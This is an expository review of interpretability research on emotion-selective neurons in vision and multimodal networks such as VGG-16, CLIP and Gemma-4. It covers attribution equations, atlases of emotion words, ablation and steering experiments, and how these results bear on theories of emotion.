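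To test whether the selective neurons contribute to classification, the team replaced the final layer of VGG-16 with two units trained to tell one category from the other two. They then set the output of the selective neurons in a layer to zero. Performance fell by as much as 80%, with the largest drops in deep layers, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Increasing the output of the selective neurons improved performance, again mostly in deep layers. The same increase in random neurons gave at best a marginal gain and sometimes a clear loss. AlexNet, a simpler network, gave similar results.

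The results from switching neurons off are more convincing than those from increasing their output, because the team chose the best strength of increase for each layer and had already used gains from increasing the output to set the 20% cut-off. Both tests also depend on the two units that the team added. They show that a classifier can use these neurons to recognise pleasant pictures, but not that the original network used them for anything similar.

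It's also unclear what the neurons detect. Pleasant pictures may contain more smiling people and baby animals, and unpleasant ones more weapons and injuries. Liu, Bo and colleagues found that simple visual features couldn't explain the differences. They also found that the neurons responded more strongly to emotional category than to object category, but they call this result preliminary because each object category had few pictures. They couldn't rule out an effect of faces or of living things in general.

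A broader survey suggests that the result isn't specific to VGG-16. In *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect*, Graham, Conwell and colleagues (2024) used features from 180 vision networks to predict how people had rated pictures for valence, arousal and beauty. The main set had 900 pictures, with valence and arousal ratings from 822 people. Without training the networks further, the researchers fitted a linear formula from each layer's features to the average ratings and tested it on pictures they hadn't used for fitting.

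On average, the networks explained 53% of the explainable variance, and the best one explained 72%. Explainable variance is the part that isn't noise, which the researchers estimated by splitting the raters in half and checking how well the two groups agreed. If 80% of the variance were explainable, 53% of that would be about 42% of the total.

The 180 networks include CLIP models, so the average alone doesn't show whether captions matter. Among networks trained on ImageNet photographs without captions, those that learned object classes did no better than those that learned without any labels, and both did better than untrained networks. So information about how pleasant a picture is seems to come from learning about images in general, without requiring captions or even object names. The formula uses a whole layer at once, though, so it doesn't show that single neurons carry this information.

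These ratings also differ from what the emotion neurons seem to detect. They measure how viewers respond to a picture, whereas a label such as "crying" describes what the picture shows. A quiet beach may be very pleasant without showing anyone's emotion, and many viewers would find a photograph of a bride in tears pleasant even though she is crying. A network could therefore predict valence ratings well without having anything like a crying neuron.

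This leaves two features that training on captions could explain: the link between images and words, and the division into named emotions. Training a network only to sort photographs by object is unlikely to make it treat a smile and the letters "joy" alike, though neither study tested whether its networks do. Captions can also name fear and anger separately, while a neuron that responds to unpleasant pictures doesn't distinguish them.

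The case for captions is weaker on the second point. Liu, Bo and colleagues build on EmoNet, a modified AlexNet that sorts pictures into 20 emotion categories. Its developers found that a linear classifier could already distinguish these categories from activity in the network's layers, especially the deeper ones. Some information about specific emotions may therefore be present without captions, even if no single neuron corresponds to "fear". One could test what captions add by training two networks of the same design on the same photographs, one with captions and one without, and running the face and word test on both. If both had neurons for frightened faces, but only the network trained with captions had neurons that also responded to the word "afraid", captions would explain the link to words but not the category itself.

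## How emotion words are built from several neurons

English has far more words for feelings than CLIP has emotion neurons, but Goh and colleagues report that the image encoder also recognises many of the more obscure emotions. Their explanation is that CLIP represents the word for such an emotion with several image neurons at once. Their article credits Nick Cammarata with discovering that "complex" emotions break down into simpler ones, using tools that Gabriel Goh had built for breaking down concepts.

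### From a word to a weight on every neuron

Because of attention pooling, a neuron's effect on the embedding varies from picture to picture. Goh and colleagues remove this variation by assuming that every grid position has the same list of activations, $x_{\text{img}}$. Each head's attention shares add up to one, so its weighted average of these identical lists is also $x_{\text{img}}$. If one ignores the position codes, the embedding is then $x_{\text{img}}$ multiplied by a fixed matrix $W$, the sum of the heads' matrices $W^h$. This gives the formula from the search for matching captions, $x_{\text{img}}^{\mathsf T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}$ divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where $x_{\text{text}}$ is the embedding of the text.

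Here, the team fixes the text instead of fixing a neuron and searching for a text. They compute the text's attribution vector, $Wx_{\text{text}}$, which has 2,560 weights, one per image neuron. Each weight is how much one unit of that neuron's activation adds to the top of the fraction. The length $\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert$ is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which word fits a picture best.

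The numerator is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either the picture or the text when the other is held fixed. Goh and colleagues call this the "morally correct structure" to focus on, because many other contrastive models have the same form. OpenAI compared the result to word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, in which meanings combine by near-linear addition.

The emotion words came from the feeling wheel that Gloria Willcox published in 1982 to help people become more aware of their emotions. Goh and colleagues put each word into three texts. For "jealous", these were "i am feeling jealous", "Me feeling jealous on my face" and "a photo of me with a jealous expression on my face". Each word therefore has three attribution vectors. (Two of the three texts mention a face, which may give extra weight to neurons for facial expressions.)

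The team then trained a classifier to name the emotion word from an attribution vector $v$. Logistic regression gives word $k$ the probability

$$P(k\mid v)=\frac{e^{\,b_k+\beta_k\cdot v}}{\sum_j e^{\,b_j+\beta_j\cdot v}}$$

where $\beta_k$ has one coefficient per image neuron and $b_k$ is a constant. The sparse version also pushes coefficients towards zero, usually with a penalty on their absolute size, so that only a few neurons remain for each word. Those neurons make up the word's "equation".

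### Two words and three neurons

An invented example with embeddings of only two numbers shows both steps. The second column gives each neuron's row of $W$, and the last two give its weight for each word:

| Neuron | Row of $W$ | "jealous" = (0.8, 0.6) | "bored" = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| relaxed | (−1, 2) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| grumpy | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The success neuron's weight for "jealous", for instance, is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.0. A picture of a runner-up scowling at a trophy might have activations of 3 for success, 0 for relaxed and 1 for grumpy. The top of the fraction is then 3 × 1.0 + 2.8 = 5.8 for "jealous" and 3 × 0.4 + 2.8 = 4.0 for "bored". A picture of a man scowling on a sofa might have activations of 0 for success, 3 for relaxed and 1 for grumpy, which gives 4.0 for "jealous" and 5.8 for "bored".

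The grumpy neuron has the largest weight for both "jealous" and "bored", but it doesn't help tell them apart. A regression on these two words alone would drop it and leave "jealous = success" and "bored = relaxed". If we add "peaceful", with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8), its weight on the grumpy neuron is only 0.4, so keeping that neuron would help the regression separate "bored" from "peaceful".

Each equation lists neurons that distinguish a word from the other words on the wheel, which may not be the neurons that add most to the match. A different list of words could therefore produce different equations. The regression used only three examples of each word and selected from up to 2,560 neurons, so many small sets of neurons would probably separate the words about equally well. The article doesn't report whether the same neurons come up with other prompts or in other CLIP models.

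### The published equations

| Word | Image neurons |
|---|---|
| jealous | success + grumpy |
| bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| interested | question mark + heart |
| inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| surprised | celebration + shock |

Most of these combinations make intuitive sense. The plus sign means that the neurons' contributions add up, so a strong term can make up for a missing one. For example, a very grumpy face with no hint of success would still match "jealous" to some degree. The minus sign means that activity in the sick neuron lowers the match with "intimate".

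The sums also leave out who feels what about whom. A picture of an athlete frowning at her own gold medal and a picture of her rival frowning at it could activate the success and grumpy neurons equally, but only the rival is likely to be jealous. CLIP may not need this distinction if most captions about jealousy accompany pictures like the second.

Some emotion words depend on neurons for objects. A lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", a painting neuron to "creative" and a neuron for destruction to "let down". More surprisingly, "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. This may be because people write embarrassed captions under old photographs of themselves, which would make the neuron useful for predicting the caption.

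The mental illness neuron, which responds to sadness at lower activations and to clinical words at higher ones, contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Goh and colleagues suggest that it combines with other emotion neurons to separate "healthy" from "unhealthy" versions of an emotion. That is plausible for "anxious", which is both an everyday word and a clinical one. But "mad" can mean either angry or insane, and the neuron responds to the rendered word "insane", so its weight for "mad" may come mostly from the second meaning. A better test would compare near-synonyms such as "worried" and "anxious", or "sad" and "depressed", and check whether the neuron's weight is clearly larger for the more clinical word in each pair.

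### Associations with groups of people

Three of the equations contain neurons for groups of people. "Accepted" includes an LGBT neuron, "confident" a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" a neuron for Asian culture. Goh and colleagues find this concerning and suspect that CLIP uses spurious correlations to caption emotions.

The correlations may come partly from captions, since those on photographs of Pride parades often mention acceptance and those about body image often mention confidence. The link between Asian culture and pressure may come from a stereotype about school and family. The weights apply to any picture that activates the neuron. If the LGBT neuron responds to a rainbow flag, the flag raises the match with "I feel accepted" even when the person holding it is crying. The article doesn't report how large these effects are on real photographs.

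Some of the connection between groups and feelings may already be present in CLIP's text encoder, before any picture is involved. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) examines CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits a picture. The paper defines a direction for valence in CLIP's text embeddings and places seven adjectives along it, including "American", "Asian", "Arab" and "African". An adjective's position correlated with its effect on the score, at about 0.70 for the adjective alone and 0.78 for phrases that combined it with an object. Seven adjectives are too few to establish the exact strength of the relationship.

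### Cleaning by hand, and a check on a blank image

Before publication, Goh and colleagues manually removed neurons that respond to bigrams, presumably pairs of letters, from the equations. This was sensible, because a neuron for "je" reveals little about jealousy. But CLIP matches letters in a picture with letters in a caption, as it did with the meaningless word "zarp", so these neurons may account for much of the match when the word "jealous" appears in the picture. The published equations therefore look more like definitions than the full ones would. The team doesn't report how many neurons it removed or how large those neurons' weights were.

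Adding and subtracting activations gives similar results for images of words. "King" − "Man" + "Woman" gives "Queen" in some cases, but only after masking neurons for spelling patterns such as "-ing".

Because the formula is approximate, the team checked every equation they showed. They ran a blank image through the encoder, raised the activation of the top neuron in the equation, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word increased. This shows that the weight of that one neuron has the right sign when the encoder uses its real attention pooling.

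The remaining terms of each equation were not tested, and neither was their sum. A higher match with "jealous" also doesn't mean that the neuron raises the match with "jealous" more than with other words. Raising the success neuron would presumably raise the match with "proud" too, perhaps by more. A blank image is also an easy case for the approximation, since its 81 positions are already nearly alike.

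A more demanding check would use photographs and raise the activations of the two neurons in an equation, first separately and then together. If "jealous = success + grumpy" holds, raising both should increase a photograph's match with "jealous" by about the sum of the two separate effects, and by more than it increases the match with "bored" or "proud".

### An atlas of emotion words

To look at all the words at once, Goh and colleagues drew an atlas of the attribution vectors, coloured by non-negative matrix factorization. This method takes a table $V$ with one row per word and one column per neuron, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers so that

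$$V\approx HF$$

Each row of $F$ is a factor, a pattern of neurons that tend to have weight together. Each row of $H$ gives the amount of each factor in one word, and these amounts determine the word's colour. Since nothing is negative, factors can only add to one another, which tends to produce factors that people can name. Attribution vectors do contain negative weights, as "− sick" shows, so the team must have altered or dropped these first, though the article doesn't explain how.

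With two factors, the method "roughly" recovered valence and arousal. The fit can only be rough, partly because both scales have a low end, while a factor can only be present or absent. Suppose one factor stands for pleasantness and the other for activation. "Bored" is low on both, so it would get almost nothing of either, and the method would reconstruct its attribution vector as nearly zero. But "bored" has two clear components, relaxed and grumpy.

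With seven factors, the analysis nearly reproduced a familiar list of emotions, Ekman's six categories (happy, surprised, sad, disgusted, fearful and angry) plus "bad". In place of "disgusted", it produced a group related to affection that contains "valued", "loving", "lonely" and "insignificant".

That group combines pleasant and unpleasant words that all concern a person's relationships with others. This fits the view of CLIP's neurons as visual versions of topics. It is also what one would expect from a model of language, since opposites often appear in similar sentences.

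The researchers choose the number of factors, so the number seven isn't a finding. Goh and colleagues note that the atlas resembles the feeling wheels that psychologists draw by hand. The researchers took the words from such a wheel, so only how the words group together can count as evidence.

### Whether the order comes from words or pictures

No picture enters the calculation of an attribution vector. For two words $a$ and $b$ with text embeddings $x_a$ and $x_b$, the similarity of their attribution vectors (before scaling for length) is

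$$(Wx_a)^{\mathsf T}(Wx_b)=x_a^{\mathsf T}\,(W^{\mathsf T}W)\,x_b$$

The matrix in the middle is the same for every pair of words. The image encoder affects the result only through this matrix, which can stretch some directions of the text embeddings and shrink others. Everything that differs from word to word comes from the text encoder. The atlas might therefore show how CLIP organises emotion words rather than pictures of emotions.

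The text encoder seems able to produce this order on its own. In *Barycentric Guidance*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) put emotion words into the text "a portrait photo of a ... face", computed CLIP's text embeddings, and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. The words fell into roughly the arrangement that valence and arousal predict, though the plot sometimes needed rotating or mirroring. The same happened with other wordings, with the bare words, and with a second CLIP model. Mannering and colleagues judged the match by eye and didn't report a correlation with human ratings.

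Their method largely failed on two text encoders from outside the CLIP family, T5 and Qwen2.5-VL, where it often placed opposite emotions side by side. CLIP's text encoder may have learned the order from pictures, since it was trained together with the image encoder. The difference may also arise because CLIP's training produces a single vector for a whole text, while T5 and Qwen produce one for each piece of it, which makes their output harder to compare in this way.

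Language models can learn much of the same structure from text alone. Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories about each. For the 45 emotions that people had rated, the leading direction in the vectors correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the next correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. They didn't find this very surprising and expected that even a simple embedding of the emotion words might show something similar.

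In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) applied the same procedure to Gemma 2 27B, a language model that hadn't been trained as an assistant. Two thirds of the way through the model, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. In the fixed vectors the model starts from, before it uses any context, they were already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Arousal also appeared only in late layers and only with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

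*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports a contrary result in Llama-3, another language model. A direction computed from nine bare emotion words sorted positive from negative film reviews no better than chance, while one computed from about 50 short passages per emotion worked fairly well. This suggests that bare words aren't always enough to find an order for emotion words in a model, though a failure with only nine points doesn't show that Llama-3 lacks one.

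A valence direction in CLIP can also be found using pictures alone, without any text. Radwan averaged the image embeddings of about 50 pictures for each of nine emotion categories and took the direction in which the nine averages differed most. Positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.636 with valence on 11,811 other pictures, while random directions never exceeded 0.112. Both sets of pictures came from EmoSet, so some of the correlation could be due to how its makers sorted the pictures.

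A cleaner example comes from Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*. They used 1,544 pictures of rooms, streets and other built spaces, without people or writing, so neither faces nor rendered words could explain the result. About 120 people rated each picture for valence, and a similar number for arousal. The researchers then tested whether pictures with similar embeddings had similar ratings, using Moran's I, which is near 0 for unrelated neighbours and rises as neighbours become more alike. The comparison network learned from labelled photographs without captions:

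| | CLIP | Vision transformer without captions |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.826 | 0.736 |
| Arousal | 0.590 | 0.553 |

CLIP's image encoder therefore organises these pictures clearly by valence and less clearly by arousal. The comparison network shows the same pattern more weakly, which fits the earlier evidence that a network can learn valence without captions. On another measure, the correlation between distance in the embedding and difference in ratings, CLIP scored clearly higher than the comparison network for valence (0.339 against 0.262) and about the same for arousal (0.201 against 0.195).

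So the valence half of the two-factor atlas probably corresponds to something on the image side, but the arousal half is less certain. Neither study tests the equations, though, and Yonekura and colleagues measured how a room affects viewers rather than what emotion a picture shows.

One could start to separate the two sources by replacing $W$ with random numbers and drawing the atlas again, a control that needs no pictures. Multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so if the same groups of words appeared, they must have come from the text embeddings.

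The main test would leave out the text encoder. Researchers could collect pictures that contain no writing, have people choose the emotion word that best fits each one, and record the activations of all 2,560 image neurons. They could then average the activations for each word, draw an atlas from the averages, and fit the sparse regression to the individual pictures. If the equation for "jealous" holds for images, pictures that people call jealous should activate the success and grumpy neurons together more often than pictures they call bored or proud. If the success neuron did not activate for the "jealous" pictures, it would add nothing to the match, however large its weight in the attribution vector.

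### Basic and constructed emotions

Goh and colleagues link their equations to the idea that basic emotions combine to form complex ones, and in a note they name the theory of constructed emotion. This is a little misleading, because the idea belongs to rival theories of basic emotion. Those theories hold that people are born with a small set of distinct emotions that others can recognise across cultures. Some versions treat other emotions as blends of these. Robert Plutchik, for example, described love as a blend of joy and trust.

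Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed the theory of constructed emotion, argues that no such set exists. In her theory, the brain makes each instance of an emotion from ingredients that aren't specific to emotion, such as general feelings of pleasantness and arousal, past experience, and concepts learned from one's culture. Two instances of fear may then have little in common besides the concept of fear.

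The equations would support the idea of blends if their terms were mostly basic emotions and the same few recurred from word to word. Grumpy does recur, and one could treat it as mild anger. But success, hearts, question marks and lightning aren't emotions, and "surprised", which is on Ekman's list, is itself a sum. If the shock neuron is actually a surprise neuron, the point about "surprised" is much weaker. The seven-factor atlas fits the theory better, except that it lacks disgust. Valence and arousal don't help decide the question, because they are compatible with a list of basic emotions.

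Constructed-emotion theory better fits these mixed combinations of neurons, and the link between embarrassment and the years 2000 to 2012 is strongly cultural. But the method would find such combinations for almost any set of words. Using a few neurons per category can also succeed outside emotion. Goh and colleagues built a sparse classifier for ImageNet's object classes that used three neurons per class on average, and its top five guesses included the right class 56.4% of the time.

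Both theories are about how emotions arise in people, whereas the equations come from a model of how people caption pictures. At most, the equations could support a claim about emotion concepts, for example that people describe jealousy in terms of success and bad temper. Constructed-emotion theory also predicts something about concepts that could be tested in CLIP, which is that instances of the same emotion vary with the situation. The attribution vector for "I feel afraid" is the same for every picture, but pictures of a climber on a ledge and a child at the dentist could get the same score from different neurons. Testing pictures of one emotion in many situations would show how often that happens.

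## Whether the neurons cause emotion judgements

The success neuron's weight for "jealous" has no effect on how CLIP judges a picture that doesn't activate the neuron. Even an active neuron may have little effect. For example, the happiness neuron could respond to every smile, but if a dozen other neurons carried the same information, CLIP would choose "a happy person" just as often without it.

### Correlation, dependence and specificity

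Researchers can show that a neuron's activity correlates with happiness by recording its activations on pictures that do and don't show happiness. To show that CLIP's output depends on the neuron, they have to change its activation and see whether the output changes. They do this by ablation, which switches the neuron off, or by steering, which raises its activation. To show that the neuron affects only judgements of happiness, they also have to measure how the same change affects judgements of other emotions.

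Suppose that three invented neurons all activate most strongly for happy faces, so they look equally good on a page of top examples. Switching them off one at a time could still have very different effects on the share of faces that CLIP labels correctly:

| Neuron switched off | Happy faces | Sad faces | Angry faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 41% |
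| C | 58% | 71% | 61% |

CLIP can judge all three emotions without neuron A. It needs neuron B for all three, perhaps because B detects faces in general. Only neuron C matters specifically for happiness.

One number can summarise this. Let $\Delta_e(f)$ be the change in accuracy on pictures of emotion $f$ after ablating the neurons for emotion $e$, and let $m$ be the number of emotions. The self-cross gap is

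$$G(e)=\Delta_e(e)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{f\neq e}\Delta_e(f)$$

A large negative gap after ablation indicates specificity. For happiness, the gap is 0 for neuron A, −0.5 points for B and −23 points for C.

Most of the published evidence on CLIP's emotion neurons is correlational. To test whether emotion judgements depend on these neurons, Goh and colleagues report only the check on a blank image, in which they raised the activation of one neuron per equation. They don't describe switching an emotion neuron off, or comparing its effect on one emotion word with its effect on the others. Their attribution vectors are calculated from the network's weights, so they predict an effect instead of measuring one.

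### Second-order effects in transformer-based CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured what neurons contribute to the output in versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture and one extra list, the class token, which becomes the embedding at the end. In each layer, attention heads copy information between the lists, and then each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to each list.

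A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token itself. This hardly varies from picture to picture, so it says little about what the neuron does. Ablating the neuron and looking at the output captures its total effect, but other neurons often make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated a neuron's second-order effect, the part of its contribution that reaches the output through the attention heads of later layers. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and picture $I$, it is

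$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\;\,P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n$$

- $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$.
- $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the share of its attention that the class token gives to position $i$, in head $h$ of the later layer $l'$.
- $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron adds, $W^{l',h}$ is the head's matrix, and $P$ converts the result into an embedding. These three are the same for every picture.

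A strong activation can contribute very little if later attention heads give its patch little attention. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the patch with a smile. If a later head gives that patch half of its attention, the head passes on 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of the neuron's vector, but if it gives the patch only a twentieth, it passes on 0.2.

The team tested these effects on ViT-B-32, a 12-layer CLIP model. They replaced the effects with their average over about 5,000 photographs and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Only neurons in fairly late layers mattered much for accuracy, mostly those in layers 8 to 10. In the larger ViT-L-14, the largest drop in accuracy was smaller and the impact was spread over more layers.

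The effects were also rare, as each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of the pictures. Replacing the effect with its average on most of the other pictures didn't change accuracy much, but replacing it on only the 100 pictures where it was largest lowered accuracy significantly. An emotion neuron that behaved like this would seem useless in a test on ordinary photographs, so a test needs to include pictures that activate it.

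Each neuron mostly pushed the embedding in one direction. Replacing its effect with a single direction, scaled for each picture, hardly changed accuracy. This supports describing a neuron by the texts it pushes the embedding towards, at least in these models.

Replacing layer 9's second-order effects with their averages reduced accuracy to 29.6%, while replacing the neurons' actual activations with their averages reduced it to 52.3%. Removing the second-order effects does more damage, even though they are only one route by which the neurons affect the output. This is because they are subtracted at the output, after every later layer has run, so nothing can compensate. The method therefore measures what neurons contribute in the intact network, which can be more than the network would lose without them. Both figures are for the whole layer, not single neurons.

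None of the examples concerns emotion. The descriptions of eight neurons include "snowy", "yacht", "runners" and "wheelchairs", but no feelings or facial expressions, even though one list of candidate texts contained the 30,000 most common English words. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, so emotion neurons could easily have gone unnoticed.

Gandelsman and colleagues also tested their neuron descriptions by using them to make images that CLIP would misclassify. To get CLIP to classify a dog as a deer, they took the 100 neurons that contributed most to the difference between the two class names and collected the words associated with them. A language model used those words to write descriptions of dogs, and an image generator made pictures from the descriptions. CLIP misclassified 22.7 of 100 such pictures on average, against 0.3 when the words came from random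 neurons. For ships and trucks, the figures were 5.7 and 0.

One could run the same test with "happy" and "sad". If CLIP mislabelled pictures of crying people surrounded by things associated with the "happy" neurons more often than pictures made from random neurons, that would be evidence that its judgement depends on the "happy" neurons, though only as a group of 100 and not individually.

The calculation is simpler for RN50x4, the model with the reported emotion neurons, because its last convolutional layer feeds straight into attention pooling. When researchers switch off a neuron in that layer, no later neuron can compensate, though other neurons in the same layer may still carry the same information.

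### Removing neurons from newer multimodal models

The strongest recent evidence on dependence and specificity comes from models that take in pictures and sound and answer in text. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* studies three of them: Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The neurons it examines are in each model's decoder, the language model that receives the encoded picture or recording and writes the answer.

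The researchers asked each model to label faces as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. Using 100 correctly recognised faces per emotion, they gave each neuron a contrast score, which measures how much more often it is active for its top emotion than for the second-highest. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. In a decoder with as many neurons as the language part of LLaVA 1.5 (352,256), that would be about 1,760 neurons per emotion.

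They then set these neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 300 other faces per emotion. As a control, they switched off equally many neurons chosen at random, and averaged the results over five random sets. Accuracy came out as follows:

| Model | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Matched emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 60.5% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 63.0% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.0% | 64.1% | 53.7% | 64.8% |
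| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.6% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 48.9% |

The last two columns give averages over the five emotions, each with its own neurons switched off. The self-cross gap is −28.3 points for Gemma and about −11 for the other two models.

The random sets show that switching off an arbitrary 0.5% of neurons does not do this much damage. But they are a fairly weak control, because a random neuron may be inactive most of the time. Accuracy on the other emotions is a better control. The neurons for anger were selected in the same way as those for sadness, yet switching them off hardly affected accuracy on sad faces on average. The pattern was less clear for neutral faces, perhaps because a model recognises neutrality partly by the absence of other emotions.

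Steering gave the opposite result. Multiplying the selected neurons' outputs by 1.5 raised Gemma's accuracy on the matched emotion by 16.5 points and lowered it on the others by 4.6. On the test set, that is about 49 more correct answers for the matched emotion and 55 fewer for the other four. The other two models also gained about as many answers as they lost. The neurons may therefore make the model choose "sad" more readily, without helping it to see which faces are sad. (A model that answered "sad" every time would get all the sad faces right.)

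Some of the damage from ablation could be of the same kind, since accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know how often the model mislabels other faces as sad.

### Transfer between faces and voices

The researchers repeated the selection with recordings of speech, then switched off the neurons selected from speech while the models identified emotions in faces. Accuracy on the matched emotion fell from 60.5% to 42.4% in Gemma, from 64.0% to 58.7% in MiniCPM and from 48.6% to 41.4% in Qwen. Switching off neurons selected from faces also affected recognition of emotions in speech. Across the three models and both directions, neurons selected from the other type of input had between 52% and 78% of the effect of neurons selected for the task itself.

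This is surprising because the two sets had few neurons in common, though the overlap was larger for matching emotions. Perhaps the few shared neurons account for much of the effect, or many neurons contribute to both tasks but narrowly missed being selected for one of them. Switching off only the shared neurons would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Transfer between the tasks does not establish that the models have neurons for sadness in any form, because both tasks end with a choice from the same five options, and neurons that represent the choice "sadness" would transfer just as well. The selected neurons were more common in middle and later layers, and the researchers warn that states near the output may partly encode the answer category.

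They give three reasons for doubting that associations with the answer words explain the whole pattern. The order of the options was random, and the models answered with a letter instead of a word. They consider the third reason more important: the neurons selected from faces and from speech overlapped for matching emotions and had emotion-specific effects, even when transferred from one task to the other. Random order and letter answers rule out neurons that only make the model more likely to choose option B or write "sadness". But none of the three reasons rules out neurons that represent the decision before the model turns it into a letter, because the face and speech tasks could share those neurons too. A better test would ablate the same neurons while the model described a picture freely, with no list of emotions in the question.

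### How the selection method changes the result

The same group had compared several ways of choosing the neurons earlier in the year. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, used three models that take in speech and three collections of emotional recordings. Again they switched off the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion. The results for Audio Flamingo 3, in percentage points of accuracy, illustrate how much the method matters:

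| Neurons selected for | Matched emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| being active often for the emotion | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| activity concentrated on few emotions (low entropy) | −6.5 | −1.9 |
| activity far from the neuron's average over all emotions | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| a large margin over the second emotion | −14.6 | +0.7 |

With random neurons, accuracy changed by only −0.1, so selecting by frequency found neurons that the model depends on. It depends on them for all emotions alike, probably because a neuron active for 95% of all speech ranks near the top for each emotion. Frequency selection also lowered accuracy for all emotions about equally in Qwen2.5-Omni, by 7 to 8 points, but had almost no effect in Kimi-Audio.

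Entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over the emotions, probably fails for the opposite reason. A neuron that is active for 0.1% of angry speech and never otherwise gets a perfect score, even though switching it off would hardly matter. The other two methods worked in all three models, with drops of about 12 to 15 points on the matched emotion and small average changes on the others.

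If Zhao and colleagues had selected neurons only by frequency or entropy, they might have concluded that these models have no neurons specific to an emotion. A failed ablation can therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong neurons. Ablating more neurons had a stronger effect on the matched emotion but also did more damage to the others.

In another experiment, the researchers let the model guess an emotion, then doubled the output of the neurons for that emotion and asked again. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +0.7 points, depending on the model and the recordings. Steering the model towards the emotion they knew to be correct had raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average. These results fit the view that the neurons push the model towards an answer whether or not it is right.

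The selected neurons also depend on the recordings. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) selected emotion neurons separately for several languages and found that the sets barely overlapped, although the neuron rankings used to select them were weakly to moderately correlated. Selecting only the top 0.5% exaggerates such differences, because a neuron that just misses the cutoff counts as absent. But even after correcting for sampling noise, they attributed only 30% to 59% of the emotion-related variation in the top neurons to effects shared by all the languages. The rest was specific to individual languages or collections of recordings, and the study's design can't fully separate those two sources.

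A model's "anger neurons" may therefore be partly specific to how anger sounds in one set of recordings. Switching them off and testing the model on the same kind of recordings wouldn't reveal this.

### Emotion on its way through a vision-language model

In *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models describe the emotion in a picture in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options. They collected pictures that contained no writing and showed one clear emotion, and used an image generator to make a neutral version of each. For each of four emotions, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the model's internal states for the two versions over many pairs.

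They then ran the model on a neutral picture but replaced the output of one attention head with its value from the emotional version. This is called activation patching. If $c$ is the cosine between the state at a later layer and the emotion's direction, the head's score is

$$R=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{neutral}}}{c_{\text{emotional}}-c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the head makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that it restores the emotional state completely.

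In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, the important attention heads differed between emotions, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. In the late layers, largely the same heads were important for all four emotions. For anger, switching off the high-scoring heads made the model's descriptions fit the emotion much less often, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

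The neurons that feed these heads also differed by layer. Some in the middle layers were associated with words like "killing", and later ones with "angry". So a middle-layer neuron may represent something in the situation that suggests anger, while a late one may represent the conclusion. This gives some independent support to the worry about late neurons in the study of faces and speech.

The evidence that these neurons matter is weaker than the evidence for the heads. Multiplying the activations of about 3% of the neurons by 1.5 raised the share of correct descriptions on one dataset from 53.9% to 59.1%. Doing the same to random neurons raised it to 55.0%. In a larger version of the model, the average gain over nine datasets was only 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues combined the neurons for all the emotions into one set, so the result can't show that any neuron matters for one emotion alone.

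They also checked another kind of specificity by running ordinary object-recognition tests with the heads and neurons amplified together. Comparing emotions only with one another would miss a neuron that is also necessary for recognising objects. Scores changed little in the two Qwen models and fell somewhat on one test in a third model.

### When removal does nothing

In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used artificial dialogues to look for neurons with consistent activity for each of six basic emotions. Removing these neurons sharply reduced accuracy for some emotions, but for others accuracy stayed about the same or even improved.

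They suggest that neurons overlap and complement one another. If so, a neuron can contribute to a judgement even if removing it leaves the judgement unchanged. Suppose that two neurons each add 3 to the score for "fear", and the model answers "fear" whenever the score exceeds 2. Removing either neuron leaves a score of 3 and the same answer, but removing both changes the answer.

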